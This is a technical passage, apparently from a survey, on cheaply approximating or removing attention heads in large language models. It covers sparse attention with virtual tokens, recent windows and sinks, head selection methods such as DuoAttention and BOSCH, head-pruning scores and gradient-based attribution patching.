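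They compared this with dropping the tail and with reading a random sample of it, scaled up to represent the whole tail. The test covered every layer and head of Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 32,000 tokens. The weight error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and substituted weights, before normalisation, divided by the sum of the true weights. HashAttention uses short codes to guess which tokens have the highest scores, while exact selection uses the actual scores.

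| Treatment of the tail | HashAttention, 1% read | HashAttention, 10% read | Exact selection, 1% read | Exact selection, 10% read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| Random sample | 0.623 | 0.398 | 0.218 | 0.093 |
| One virtual token | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

Sampling has a large weight error because the sampled tokens get far too much weight and the others get none. (It also spends half its reading budget on the sample, which leaves a larger tail.)

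The virtual token barely improves on dropping the tail in this table, but the gap between the two methods was much wider when Yu and colleagues measured the output error of two heads. The virtual token gave the lowest error at every reading budget with HashAttention, but only at small budgets with exact selection.

Similar weight errors can produce different output errors because the weight error doesn't depend on the values. Suppose the tail holds 20% of the weight, so dropping it gives a weight error of 0.2, and the tokens that are read have an average value of (1, 0). If the tail's average is also (1, 0), dropping it doesn't change the output. If the tail's average is (-1, 0), the true output is (0.6, 0), and dropping the tail gives (1, 0), a relative error of 67%.

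Yu and colleagues derive the output errors exactly. Let τ be the tail's true share of the weight, u its attention-weighted average value, v̄_T its plain average, and μ the virtual token's weight as a share of the true total. Then

error when dropping = τ (z − u) / (1 − τ)

error with the virtual token = [τ (v̄_T − u) + (τ − μ)(z − v̄_T)] / (1 − τ + μ)

If the virtual token has the right weight (μ = τ), the remaining error is τ (v̄_T − u). This is the earlier covariance error, restricted to the tail and multiplied by the tail's share, τ.

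In practice the virtual token has too little weight, because the exponential function curves upwards. Two unread tokens with scores of 0 and 4 have a combined weight of 1 + 54.6 = 55.6, but a virtual token that stands for both and has their average score has a weight of only 2 × exp(2) = 14.8. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the virtual token gets exp(−σ²/2) of the true weight. With HashAttention at 1%, σ was 2.47, so the virtual token would get about 5%. The bell curve is only an approximation, but a shortfall of this size limits how much a single virtual token can improve on dropping the tail.

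The full OpenAttention method therefore divides the tokens into groups with similar scores and gives each group its own virtual token. With 64 groups, the spread of scores within a group was 1.05, compared with 1.83 when the groups were consecutive stretches of text. By the same estimate, each virtual token has about 58% of its group's weight. The method also reads more tokens individually in the groups where it estimates that the average would cause the most error.

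On the harder tasks in RULER, OpenAttention scored 86.3 while reading 1% of the cache, compared with 87.0 for full attention. Dropping the tail scored 48.2, and sampling scored 36.3. Averaging accounts for only part of the improvement. At a 5% budget with HashAttention choosing the tokens, dropping the tail scored 71.6. Virtual tokens raised the score to 77.9, and better selection and a better division of the budget then raised it to 86.8.

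Sampling does much better when it isn't uniform. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) samples unread tokens with probabilities based on estimated attention scores, and corrects each token's weight for its chance of selection. This can pick up a heavily attended token with an unusual value, which an average would dilute. Reading about 2% of a 32,000-token cache in Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 83.7 on hard RULER tasks, compared with 66.7 for uniform sampling and 78.8 for exact selection with the tail dropped. Full attention scored 88.8. On texts of 128,000 tokens, however, exact selection scored 56.1 and the method 47.5. These results can't be compared directly with OpenAttention's because the tasks and budgets differ.

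### Why correlated keys and values cause trouble

The covariance in the error formula is between weights and values, but the weights come from keys. If tokens with similar keys also have similar values, a query that favours certain keys automatically favours certain values. Nordenram and Dittmann (2026), in *ClusterAttention*, studied this in models where each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They write the error from dropping unread tokens as

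z − z_read = (1 − w)(z_unread − z_read)

where w is the share of weight on the tokens read, and z_read and z_unread are the outputs of attention over each set alone. Methods that select tokens usually try to make w large. But when keys and values are correlated, choosing the best-matching keys also pulls z_read away from z_unread. Capturing 90% of the weight with a gap of 5 gives an error of 0.5, which is worse than capturing 60% with a gap of 1.

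This can make random groups of tokens surprisingly competitive. Nordenram and Dittmann tested them on TabPFN-3, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On all six datasets, the model was at least as accurate with random groups and 40% of the keys read as it was with SVOO, an existing method that forms groups carefully and was set to capture 80% of the attention weight.

ClusterAttention forms groups of tokens with similar keys, reads the best-matching groups in full and represents each remaining group by its average key and value. The exact error is then

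z − estimate = (1/D) × sum over unread groups of m_c [δ_c (v̄_c − z) + Cov_c(w, v)]

In each group c, m_c is the number of tokens, v̄_c is the average value, and Cov_c(w, v) is the covariance of weights and values. The term δ_c is the amount by which the weight computed from the average key falls below the average weight. D is the total weight after the substitution divided by the true total, and is normally close to 1.

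In DINOv2, an image model, the covariance part was roughly ten times as large as the part from understated weights, although the researchers tested this only briefly. The difference is plausible for groups whose scores have a small spread σ, because the covariance part shrinks in proportion to σ while the part from understated weights shrinks in proportion to σ². In a single large tail, where the spread is wide, the understated weights can matter much more.

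Adding the averages improved DINOv2's results when the groups had similar keys, but made them worse when the groups were random. A random group contains the full range of keys and values, so its plain average loses the link between them. Dropping random groups does less harm because the remaining tokens still preserve that link. This is direct evidence that when keys and values are correlated, using a group's average can be worse than dropping the group.

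TabPFN-3 kept at least 99% of its accuracy on all six datasets when similar keys were grouped and 10% of the groups were read in full. The model does not generate text, so the result may not apply to language models.

### Averages over many texts

The mean-value proxy averages over the positions in one text. A head can also have an average over many texts, and the two averages need not be similar. Adler and colleagues use the second kind. For queries of token type s, they write the average of a head's contribution as

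sum over token types t of [average attention to t × average value of t + covariance of the two]

The "attention mean field" keeps the products and drops the covariance. Given the true average stream vectors at each layer, it predicted the average attention output well in five models, with cosines between 0.78 and 0.87 after centring. In the three models tested for this, dropping the covariance lowered the cosine for the next layer's vectors by at most about 0.005 per layer.

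The covariance may still matter in a particular text. Averaging over texts removes what is specific to each one, and Adler and colleagues conclude that the small covariance term carries context-specific computation.

One of their tests comes closer to the mean-value proxy. They kept each query's total attention to the 1,000 most common token types but spread it evenly among those types. The average cosine with the true vectors fell from 0.91 to 0.78 in GPT-2 and from 0.83 to 0.67 in Gemma-2 2B. This was no better than running each token without context, which gave 0.80 and 0.69. The test differs from the proxy in that it weights all the listed types equally, while the proxy weights each type by how often it occurs.

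Other researchers have kept the value vectors from the current text and fixed only the attention. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention matrices of trained models with constant ones, averaged over many inputs, and the models kept most of their performance. A constant matrix can still give some positions, such as the first token or the previous one, far more weight than others, so this result doesn't support using the plain average. Adler and colleagues also cite Raganato and colleagues (2020), who replaced all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model with fixed positional patterns and lost no quality. A model trained with fixed patterns can adapt its other parts to them, but a model whose heads are replaced after training can't.

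### Shared averages under grouped-query attention

Heads that share value vectors under grouped-query attention also share one average, so Llama-3.1-8B has only 8 different averages per layer. For two heads in the same group, the true difference in output is

z^1 − z^2 = n × [Cov(a^1, v) − Cov(a^2, v)]

The average cancels out of this difference, so the two heads' outputs differ only in the part that the proxy leaves out.

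The estimated writes can still differ, because each head multiplies the shared average by its own output block:

estimated write of head h = W_O^h v̄

Ranking the heads in a group by the length of this vector therefore ranks them by how much their output blocks stretch the same vector, v̄. The ranking does not depend on where the heads attend. The group's estimated writes sum to (W_O^1 + W_O^2 + W_O^3 + W_O^4) v̄, so replacing all four heads with the proxy reduces the group to one head that attends evenly to everything and whose output block is the sum of theirs.

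Using the average only for unread tokens preserves more of the difference between heads, since each head still applies its own weights to the tokens it reads. But Ribar and colleagues found that models with grouped-query attention did better without the averaging step, and they left it out for Llama 3 and Mistral. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that SparQ adds up the estimated scores of all heads in a group and reads the same tokens for each of them. A token that matters to only one head may then go unread, and the average is a poor substitute for that token's value vector.

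However, Yu and colleagues obtained their gains on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, so this design doesn't rule out averaging. Their method computes each virtual token's weight from the head's own query and the average key, and it uses many averages per group of heads, whereas SparQ uses one. Two heads that share these averages can therefore combine them in different proportions.

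## When do the most recent value vectors match the head's output?

A recent-value proxy uses only the latest tokens. It either runs the head's normal attention over a short window or takes the single latest value vector. This saves memory because software can discard the older keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, a window of 320 tokens takes about 42 megabytes, however long the text is.

### The error of a recent window

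Let m be the total weight that a head gives to the tokens in the window R. Attention over the window alone divides each of those weights by m, so that they sum to one again. Call its output z_R, and let z_far be the output of attention over all the other tokens alone. The full output is m z_R + (1 − m) z_far, so the error takes the form that Nordenram and Dittmann give for any unread tokens:

z − z_R = (1 − m)(z_far − z_R)

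The error is small if the window receives nearly all the attention weight, or if the distant tokens produce much the same output as the recent ones. A head that attends evenly to 10,000 tokens gives the most recent 256 only 2.6% of its weight. But if those 256 value vectors resemble a random sample of the whole text, the typical error is about a sixteenth of the values' spread. Real windows are probably less representative, since neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic.

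The shortest window contains only the current token n, and the formula becomes

z − v_n = (1 − a_n)(z_far − v_n)

Estimating a head's output from the current value vector alone requires no queries or keys. The estimate is exact for a head that attends only to the current token, but it fails for a head that attends to the previous token, whose output a window of two tokens would reproduce perfectly. Basavaraj and Kumar found an average cosine of 0.48 between head outputs and the current value vector in GPT-2, which suggests that few heads come close to an exact match.

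For the toy head, the results are as follows.

| Tokens used | Weight held, query A | Relative error, query A | Weight held, query B | Relative error, query B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| Latest two | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Sink and latest two | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

Under query A, every version leaves out the second token, which has 70% of the weight. Under query B, adding the sink makes a large difference even though its value vector is close to zero.

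The sink's weight controls the length of the output. If the sink has weight w and a value near zero, leaving it out makes the estimate about 1/(1 − w) times as long as the true output, as with the plain average, even if the window holds all the remaining weight. Keeping the sink's key and value alongside the window corrects this and requires one extra cache entry.

### Little distant attention can still matter

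In the last row of the table, the sink and the two latest tokens hold 99% of the weight under query B, yet the output is off by 28%. The missing 1% falls on a value vector about 29 times as long as the head's output. The relative error is

(1 − m) × ‖z_far − z_R‖ / ‖z‖

so a small weight outside the window is enough only if the distant values are not much longer than the output itself. Heads that rely on a sink have short outputs, which makes this condition harder to meet.

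Real value vectors make the problem slightly worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a correlation of -0.287 between the log of a token's attention weight and the log of its value vector's length relative to the head's output. Tokens that receive little attention therefore tend to have somewhat longer value vectors, although attention sinks, which have large weights and short vectors, probably account for part of the correlation.

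An early method, from *Model Tells You What to Discard* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), chooses which tokens each head keeps without using their value vectors. It tests several rules on each head after the head has processed the prompt. The smallest cache holds only special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text token. Larger ones add punctuation, then the tokens that have received the most attention, then recent tokens, and the last rule keeps everything. Each head gets the smallest cache that reproduces its attention weights to within a set tolerance, for example 5%. The toy head under query B would pass that test with the sink and the two latest tokens, despite the 28% error in its output.

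They also found that most heads in the middle layers of Llama 1 65B placed over 95% of their attention on special tokens, which act as the sink. For these heads, a recent window that excludes the special tokens would hold almost none of the attention weight.

### Local heads and heads that reach back

A window of recent value vectors works well for previous-token heads and other heads that attend mainly to nearby text. It works poorly for induction heads and retrieval heads, which can attend to tokens outside the window. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada", an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and helps the model copy it. Retrieval heads fetch a fact from wherever it appears in the context.

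The proxy still works for such a head when the earlier mention is inside the window. A head that only occasionally attends to tokens before the window can therefore have a high average m on ordinary text, while the proxy fails on the few tokens where the head's contribution matters most.

Errors also pass from one layer to the next. In *Δ Attention*, Willette, Lee and Hwang (2025) used sink-plus-window attention in every head of Llama-3.1-8B while the model read a 131,000-token prompt, then let it attend to the whole cache while answering. One task asked for the random identifier paired with a given key. Accuracy was 0%, compared with 62% for full attention, even though each pair fitted easily inside the 2,048-token window. Willette and colleagues attribute this to shifted head outputs, which changed the later layers' queries and keys so that they no longer matched.

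Their correction computes full attention at every 64th position, where it measures the difference z − z_R exactly. It then adds the same difference to the windowed outputs at the following 63 positions:

estimate at position t + j = z_R at t + j + (z − z_R at t)

The correction works if the part of the output that the window misses changes slowly from one token to the next. With it, accuracy on the identifier task rose to 44%, and the score across RULER tasks of this length rose from 27.5 to 64.4. Full attention scored 73.2. Enlarging the window to 32,000 tokens without the correction gave only 49.2, so the missing distant part matters more here than window size.

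Using the exact outputs at every 64th position without passing the difference on to the other positions gave 52.7. The correction made head outputs more similar to those of full attention in the lower layers, but the benefit disappeared by layer 10 and returned only near the end of the model. That comparison used a single prompt and ran each method through the whole model, which means it measures accumulated errors as well as each head's own.

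### DuoAttention: learning which heads can use a window

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, gave the window only to heads that could do without the rest of the text. They attached a gate α, between 0 and 1, to each key-value head, and mixed its full output z with its output z_S over the sink and recent tokens:

gated output = α z + (1 − α) z_S

By the window identity, with m now including the sink's weight, the gated output differs from the true one by

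(1 − α)(1 − m)(z_far − z_S)

All gates start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then lowers them while trying to keep the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes the logits, close to the original. The quantity it minimises is

squared change in the last hidden state + 0.05 × sum of the gates

In the training texts, the model must repeat ten 32-word passkeys hidden in a long document. Only the passkey tokens count towards the first term, because most words in ordinary text can be predicted from nearby words and would reveal little about distant attention. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training adjusts at most a few thousand numbers over 2,000 steps.

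Matching the last hidden state accounts for the value vectors, the output matrix and everything later layers do. It does not require each head's output to match, so a head can get a low gate even if z_S is a poor estimate of z, as long as the error does not harm passkey recall. In a test on Mistral-7B, gates trained this way identified retrieval heads better than attention weights did. Training with both the sink and the recent tokens worked better than training with either alone.

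After training, heads with gates above a threshold keep full attention, and the others attend only to the sink and recent tokens. The model never trains with this all-or-nothing choice. During training, a gate of 0.5 halves a head's error, but afterwards the head has either the full error or none.

Xiao and colleagues kept full attention for 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% of the key-value heads in Llama-3-8B. The other heads attended only to 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones. Both models performed about as well as the originals on most long-text tasks. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in Llama-2-7B and 1.67 in Llama-3-8B, and decoding was up to 2.18 and 1.50 times as fast, respectively.

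Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, which may explain why it needed full attention for more of its heads. If one head in eight retrieves distant information and these heads are randomly distributed, about 41% of the groups of four contain at least one such head and must keep the whole cache.

Llama-3-70B benefits from choosing which heads keep the full cache. With half the cache, DuoAttention scored 47.1% on a programming benchmark, compared with 47.9% for the full cache. The model scored only 5.6% when every head had a sink and a recent window of the same total size. The drop was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where DuoAttention and the full cache both scored 79.4% and the uniform method scored 77.5%.

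### BOSCH: scores for single heads and a search over sets

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) compares a search that tests whole sets of heads with six scores for how local each head is. It limits 25% to 87.5% of the heads in four Qwen3 models to windows of 1,024 tokens, always treating heads that share keys and values as a unit. The simplest score is m, the attention weight inside the window, averaged over positions. Another multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, squares the product, and measures how much of the total falls inside the window.

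The search evaluates a set of heads by running the model with every head in the set windowed. It first estimates how many heads can be windowed in each layer, working down from the top layer, and then chooses heads jointly across groups of layers. It tests each set on 64 texts of 32,000 tokens, each with a hidden fact to recall. The table gives four of the six accuracy scores for Qwen3-8B on new tasks of this kind, where the unchanged model scored 99.1.

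| How the windowed heads were chosen | 25% of heads | 50% of heads | 75% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight inside the window | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 |
| Distance to the most attended token | 98.0 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| Attention to earlier copies of repeated text | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Weight inside the window, adjusted by gradient | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 |
| Search over sets | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 |

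With a quarter of the heads windowed, almost any score works. At 75%, adjusting the weights by their estimated effect on the loss nearly triples the result of using the average weight alone. But on LongBench, both methods did equally poorly at that level (25.8 and 26.0, compared with 57.1 for the unchanged model), so the gradient may help only with recalling hidden facts. The search had an advantage because it was tuned on similar texts, but it also led on LongBench, with 31.6.

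Scoring heads individually leads to poor choices partly because heads can be redundant. If two heads do the same job, both can be scored as safe to window even though only one can be windowed safely. Windowing a head can also change the inputs to later heads, so a head that was local in the original model may not stay local.

A fixed ranking always produces nested sets, in which every head windowed at 25% is also windowed at 50%. When the target rose from 25% to 50%, the search dropped 26% to 30% of the heads it had first chosen. If the two sets were unrelated, it would have dropped 50% on average, so the sets overlap considerably but are far from nested. Some of these changes may be noise, because the search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

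When Ghaddar and colleagues also put the dropped heads back into the 50% set in place of randomly chosen members, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 79.5. Any change to an optimised set is likely to lower accuracy, but a drop this large suggests that heads that are safe to window in a small set may not be safe in a larger one.

The search took between 4 and 14 hours on eight processors, while the scores took less than an hour. Even after the search, windowing half the heads lowered Qwen3-8B's LongBench score from 57.1 to 41.8, a much larger loss than DuoAttention reported for Llama-3-8B. The models differ, but the type of window may also explain part of the gap, because sliding-window attention normally covers only the latest tokens, while DuoAttention also keeps the sink.

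### HydraHead: selecting heads by intervention

*HydraHead* describes a way to choose heads by changing their outputs. The researchers prepared pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact to retrieve, such as one number in place of another. They replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and computed

effect = (L − L_patched) / (L − L_other)

L is the correct answer's logit minus the false answer's logit. L_patched is this difference after the replacement, and L_other is the difference when the whole prompt is changed. The researchers held later attention outputs at their original values so that other heads could not compensate.

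This first step finds heads that write directly towards the answer. A second step finds earlier heads that feed into them, by passing only the changed signal from the earlier head to the later one. Each head's score is the larger of its two effects, multiplied by the share of retrieval tests in which it matters. The final ranking weights retrieval and general ability equally.

In Qwen3-1.7B, 29 of the 448 heads were critical for retrieval, with effects of at least 0.01, and 407 had effects below 0.005. Ten layers contained both kinds, so replacing heads a layer at a time would either remove critical heads or keep many unnecessary ones.

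The researchers kept full attention in a quarter of the heads and gave the rest linear attention, which compresses the entire past into a fixed-size summary. When they chose the full-attention heads by their ranking, the retrained model retrieved a single fact from texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens with 98.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 85.6% with the same number of full-attention heads at fixed places in every layer, and 59.4% with heads chosen at random across the model. These results help identify heads that need exact access to distant tokens, but they do not test a recent window, because linear attention still carries some information from the whole text.

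Here too, picking the heads that ranked highest individually did not produce the best set. Keeping only the top one-eighth of heads by rank gave 81.4%. Requiring at least one full-attention head in each layer raised this to 88.7%, even though lower-ranked heads replaced some higher-ranked ones. Both sets contained about 56 heads, nearly twice the number classed as critical, so a head that has little effect on its own may still be needed.

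### Fixed rules written as programs

Within a window, a head still computes its attention weights from queries and keys. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces those weights with the output of a Python program that receives only the text. A program might attend to the previous token, the first token or a grammatically related word. The head then applies the program's weights to its own value vectors as usual.

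A language model wrote the programs after seeing examples of each head's attention. Hayes and colleagues scored them by overlap:

overlap = (sum of the smaller of each pair of weights) / (sum of the larger of each pair)

If a program puts a share e of the weight on the wrong tokens, the overlap is (1 − e)/(1 + e). The best median overlap was about 0.70, which corresponds to misplacing 18% of the weight. A recent window that holds 82% of the weight would get the same score. As with windows, the error in the head's output depends on the value vectors of the tokens involved.

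The researchers therefore ran the models with programs replacing some of the heads, starting with the best-matched ones. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced, which shows that the choice of program matters.

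Setting the same heads to zero is a more demanding comparison. Programs did better than zeros at every replacement level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads replaced were mostly attending to attention sinks and could be removed with little effect. Even if a program matches such a head's attention almost perfectly, that doesn't show it can replace a head that contributes much.

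The mean-value and latest-value proxies are the two simplest rules of this kind, since one spreads the weight evenly and the other puts it all on the current token. No published study appears to have scored both on the same heads. Hayes and colleagues included even attention as a baseline, and their best programs beat it in every model, but they compared only attention patterns. Wu and colleagues compared an estimate that takes little compute with true head outputs on 30 texts of 8,192 tokens, but did not test either proxy separately.

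Such a comparison would probably need many queries for each head, because the more accurate proxy can change with the query. In the toy head, the plain average has a smaller relative error than the two latest tokens under query A (0.64 against 1.01) but a larger one under query B (6.7 against 3.7).

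## Do cheap scores predict what happens when a head is removed?

Choosing which heads to remove requires only ranking them by how much the model's performance depends on each one. Some scores can be computed from a single run of the model, while others require gradients or many runs.

### Scores from a single run

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve scores in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Six of them are raw measurements:

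| Score | What it measures | Value that suggests an inactive head |
|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Attention entropy | How widely the head spreads its weight, on average | Low |
| First-token value length | Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average value length | Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Last output length | Length of z at the last position | Low |
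| Average output length | Average length of z over all positions | Low |

The other six divide each measurement by its average over the heads in the same layer. This matters because typical lengths differ a lot between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value length of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The researchers tested each score with the MMLU procedure described earlier, which finds the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. They chose which heads to zero separately for each of the 14,042 questions, and they computed the scores in later layers with the chosen heads in earlier layers already zeroed.

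| Model | First-token weight | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14% | 20.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Average output length relative to the layer was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. On average, first-token weight missed more than 7% of all heads, over half of those that could be removed using the best other score.

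The 12.18% average somewhat overstates what an engineer who has to choose a score in advance could expect, because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same questions used to measure its success. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, relative output length allowed 7.29% of heads to be removed, compared with 8.78% for the best score.

The researchers repeated the test on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Using the best of the other scores, they could remove an average of 21.38% of heads on PIQA and 14.45% on WinoGrande, compared with 10.01% and 6.90% using first-token weight. Relative output length was the best score in only five models on PIQA and seven on WinoGrande. Some individual results also look unstable. On PIQA, using first-token weight, they could remove no heads from Llama-3.1-8B but 31.30% from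 its instruction-tuned version.

In one OLMo-2 model, selecting 15% of heads as "inactive" on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so some of those heads produced nearly half their layer's average output. The experiment shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions without such heads, but not that they do nothing. It also didn't test whether the model could still generate longer answers, where a single wrong token can derail the rest.

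### Value lengths and sink weights make opposite mistakes

Average value length does not depend on where a head attends, so it tends to overstate the output of a head that attends mostly to an attention sink. The toy head's value vectors have an average length of 1.775, but its output under query B has a length of only 0.137. A removal rule based on value length would probably keep this head.

Using first-token weight leads to the opposite mistake because it doesn't depend on the values. Suppose the toy head's sink had the value (3, 0) instead of (0.1, 0). The weight on it would still be 0.97, but the output would have length 2.95. A rule based on first-token weight would remove the head in both cases.

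This rule also misses heads whose sink is not the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as a sink and that OLMo-2 7B uses two sink tokens, which helps explain why first-token weight did so badly in these models. Output length avoids both mistakes because z already combines the weights with the values.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For each value, output and entropy score, less than 19% of the selected heads were also selected by first-token weight. Two random selections of that size would share about 10% of their heads.

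### Skipping sink heads during generation

Software has to run a head to measure its output length, which is why SinkRouter relies on the alignment between the queries and the first token's key. Liu and colleagues justify replacing the output of a head that attends mainly to the sink with zeros by a simple bound. If the sink has a weight of at least 1 − δ and a value no longer than ε, and the longest other value has length V, then

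‖z‖ ≤ ε + δV

For the toy head under query B, the bound is 0.1 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.22, and the true length is 0.137. SinkRouter is designed to skip heads with a sink weight above 0.65. Near that threshold the bound is much weaker, because it allows an output about a third as long as the longest value vector. Real outputs are usually shorter because the remaining weight is spread over many tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B heads with a sink weight of about 0.6, no other token received more than about 0.04 on average.

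Liu and colleagues also directly measured the vectors that heads add to the residual stream. In most layers, heads with a sink weight above 0.7 added much shorter vectors than heads with a sink weight below 0.3. The first two layers did not follow this pattern, so SinkRouter never skips heads there.

It predicted which groups are sinks with an average precision of about 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing would have an average precision roughly equal to the fraction of groups that are sinks, so 0.77 is impressive only if that fraction is much lower.

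SinkRouter skipped about 60% of groups. Average LongBench scores fell from 50.58 to 49.89 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.27 to 37.92 in Yi-9B-200K and from 54.64 to 54.56 in Llama-3.1-70B. Yi-9B-200K's score for finding the right passage fell more than its average, from 59.5 to 50.5. With a similar cache budget, limiting every head in Llama-3.1-8B to the first four tokens and a recent window lowered the average to 32.82. Keeping recent and heavily attended tokens worked as well as the full cache, with an average of 50.61.

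SinkRouter can skip far more heads than Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero, probably because it skips heads only during generation and selects them again for each token. Zeroing a head for a whole question also removes it at the few positions in the prompt where it may matter.

### Zeros or a stored average?

In *Early Prediction of Dynamic Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Sedghi, Pal and colleagues found that replacing a low-output head's output with a stored average was not significantly better than replacing it with zeros, even though such heads rarely output exactly zero. For each input to OPT-1.3B, they ranked heads by output length and replaced the lowest outputs with zeros, the head's own average output over a large set of Wikipedia articles, or the average output of heads with the same rank.

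This is compatible with Li and Janson's finding that zeroing did much more damage than mean ablation, because they ablated components regardless of how large their outputs were. When a head's output is already short, zero is close to it, while the stored average also includes outputs from inputs on which the head was active, as with the toy head under query B.

Sedghi and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which heads would have short outputs from the stream vectors of the layer before, so that a head could be skipped without running it first. Skipping 25% of heads raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 13.5 to 13.6, but skipping 50% raised it to 25.2 and skipping 75% raised it to 158.7. Perplexity still rose to 25.9 at 50% when the network used stream vectors from the current layer, so predicting from the previous layer was not the main cause of the damage.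 Output length can identify a modest number of heads that the model can do without, but not half of them.

### Estimating removal with a gradient

None of these scores depends on the task, so a long output that the rest of the model ignores still scores highly. A gradient takes the answer into account. Let L be the loss and g its gradient with respect to z. For a small change in z, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of that change with g. Setting z to zero is a change of −z, which gives

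L(without the head) − L(with the head) ≈ −z · g

If the result is positive, removing the head should make the model worse. One backward pass gives g for every head, so this estimate avoids the separate run that each ablation needs.

Michel and colleagues arrived at the same quantity in 2019 by multiplying each head's output by a gate ξ. The slope of the loss with respect to ξ, at ξ = 1, is z · g by the chain rule. Their importance score is

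importance = average over texts of |z · g|

If a head helps on one text and harms on another, taking the absolute value keeps the two effects from cancelling to a score of zero. But it also means a consistently harmful head can get the same score as a consistently helpful one.

Unlike the direct effect, the gradient includes the responses of later layers. In the toy model, where a later layer cancels 70% of the head's direct effect, the gradient of token P's logit with respect to z is (0.015, 0.45). Under query A, the gradient estimate is 2.81 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.087, which equals the total effect, while the direct effect is 0.291. The match is exact only because the toy model is linear.

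The gradient also accounts for the final normalisation. In the earlier example, removing a head lowered the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Taking the gradient through the normalisation would give an estimated drop of about 0.2.

### Attribution patching

The same approximation works for replacements other than zero, such as those in activation patching, which copies one activation from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" run on a slightly different prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes how to estimate this with a gradient:

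estimated effect = (z_clean − z_corrupted) · g_corrupted

Here g is the gradient of the chosen measure, such as the difference between two logits, in the corrupted run. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so attribution patching uses roughly 30,000 times less compute.

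Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream. This fits the derivation, which assumes a small change. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates, then doing real patching on the top ones. False negatives are worse than false positives here, because real patching will catch the false positives, while an important head missing from the list never gets tested.

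The estimates can be added together for heads in the same layer, but not for heads in different layers, because an earlier head can affect the output of a later one.

### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient measures the slope of the loss at one point, and the loss can be nearly flat there even when removing the head would change it a lot. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the head raises the correct token's logit by 4 relative to the other's, and nothing else favours either. The correct token then has a probability of 0.982, and the loss is 0.018. Without the head, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, so the head's true effect is 0.675. The gradient-based estimate is 4 × 0.018 = 0.072, about a ninth of the true effect.

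Measuring the logit difference instead of the loss avoids this failure, but the same problem can occur inside the model. If a later head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its queries or keys hardly affects its attention weights, although a large change could shift them completely to other tokens.

An estimate can also fail when a head's direct effect and the response of later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 0.50 and the estimated response is −0.49, the total is 0.01, and a small error in either part could make an important head look unimportant.

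Kramár and colleagues addressed both problems in *AtP\** (2024). When patching queries or keys, their method recomputes the attention softmax exactly instead of approximating it from its slope. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the results. This makes the method less likely to overlook a head, but the averaged score no longer estimates the signed effect of removing it.

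Integrated gradients fix the flat slope by averaging the gradient along a path from zero to the full output:

true effect = z · (average of g along the path from 0 to z)

In the two-token example, four evenly spaced points on the path give 0.665, very close to 0.675. But each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so following a separate path for each head takes more compute than ablating it. Scaling all the heads up together avoids most of this compute, but the scores then divide the combined effect among the heads and no longer predict what happens when one is removed.

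### Testing the gradient score against real removal

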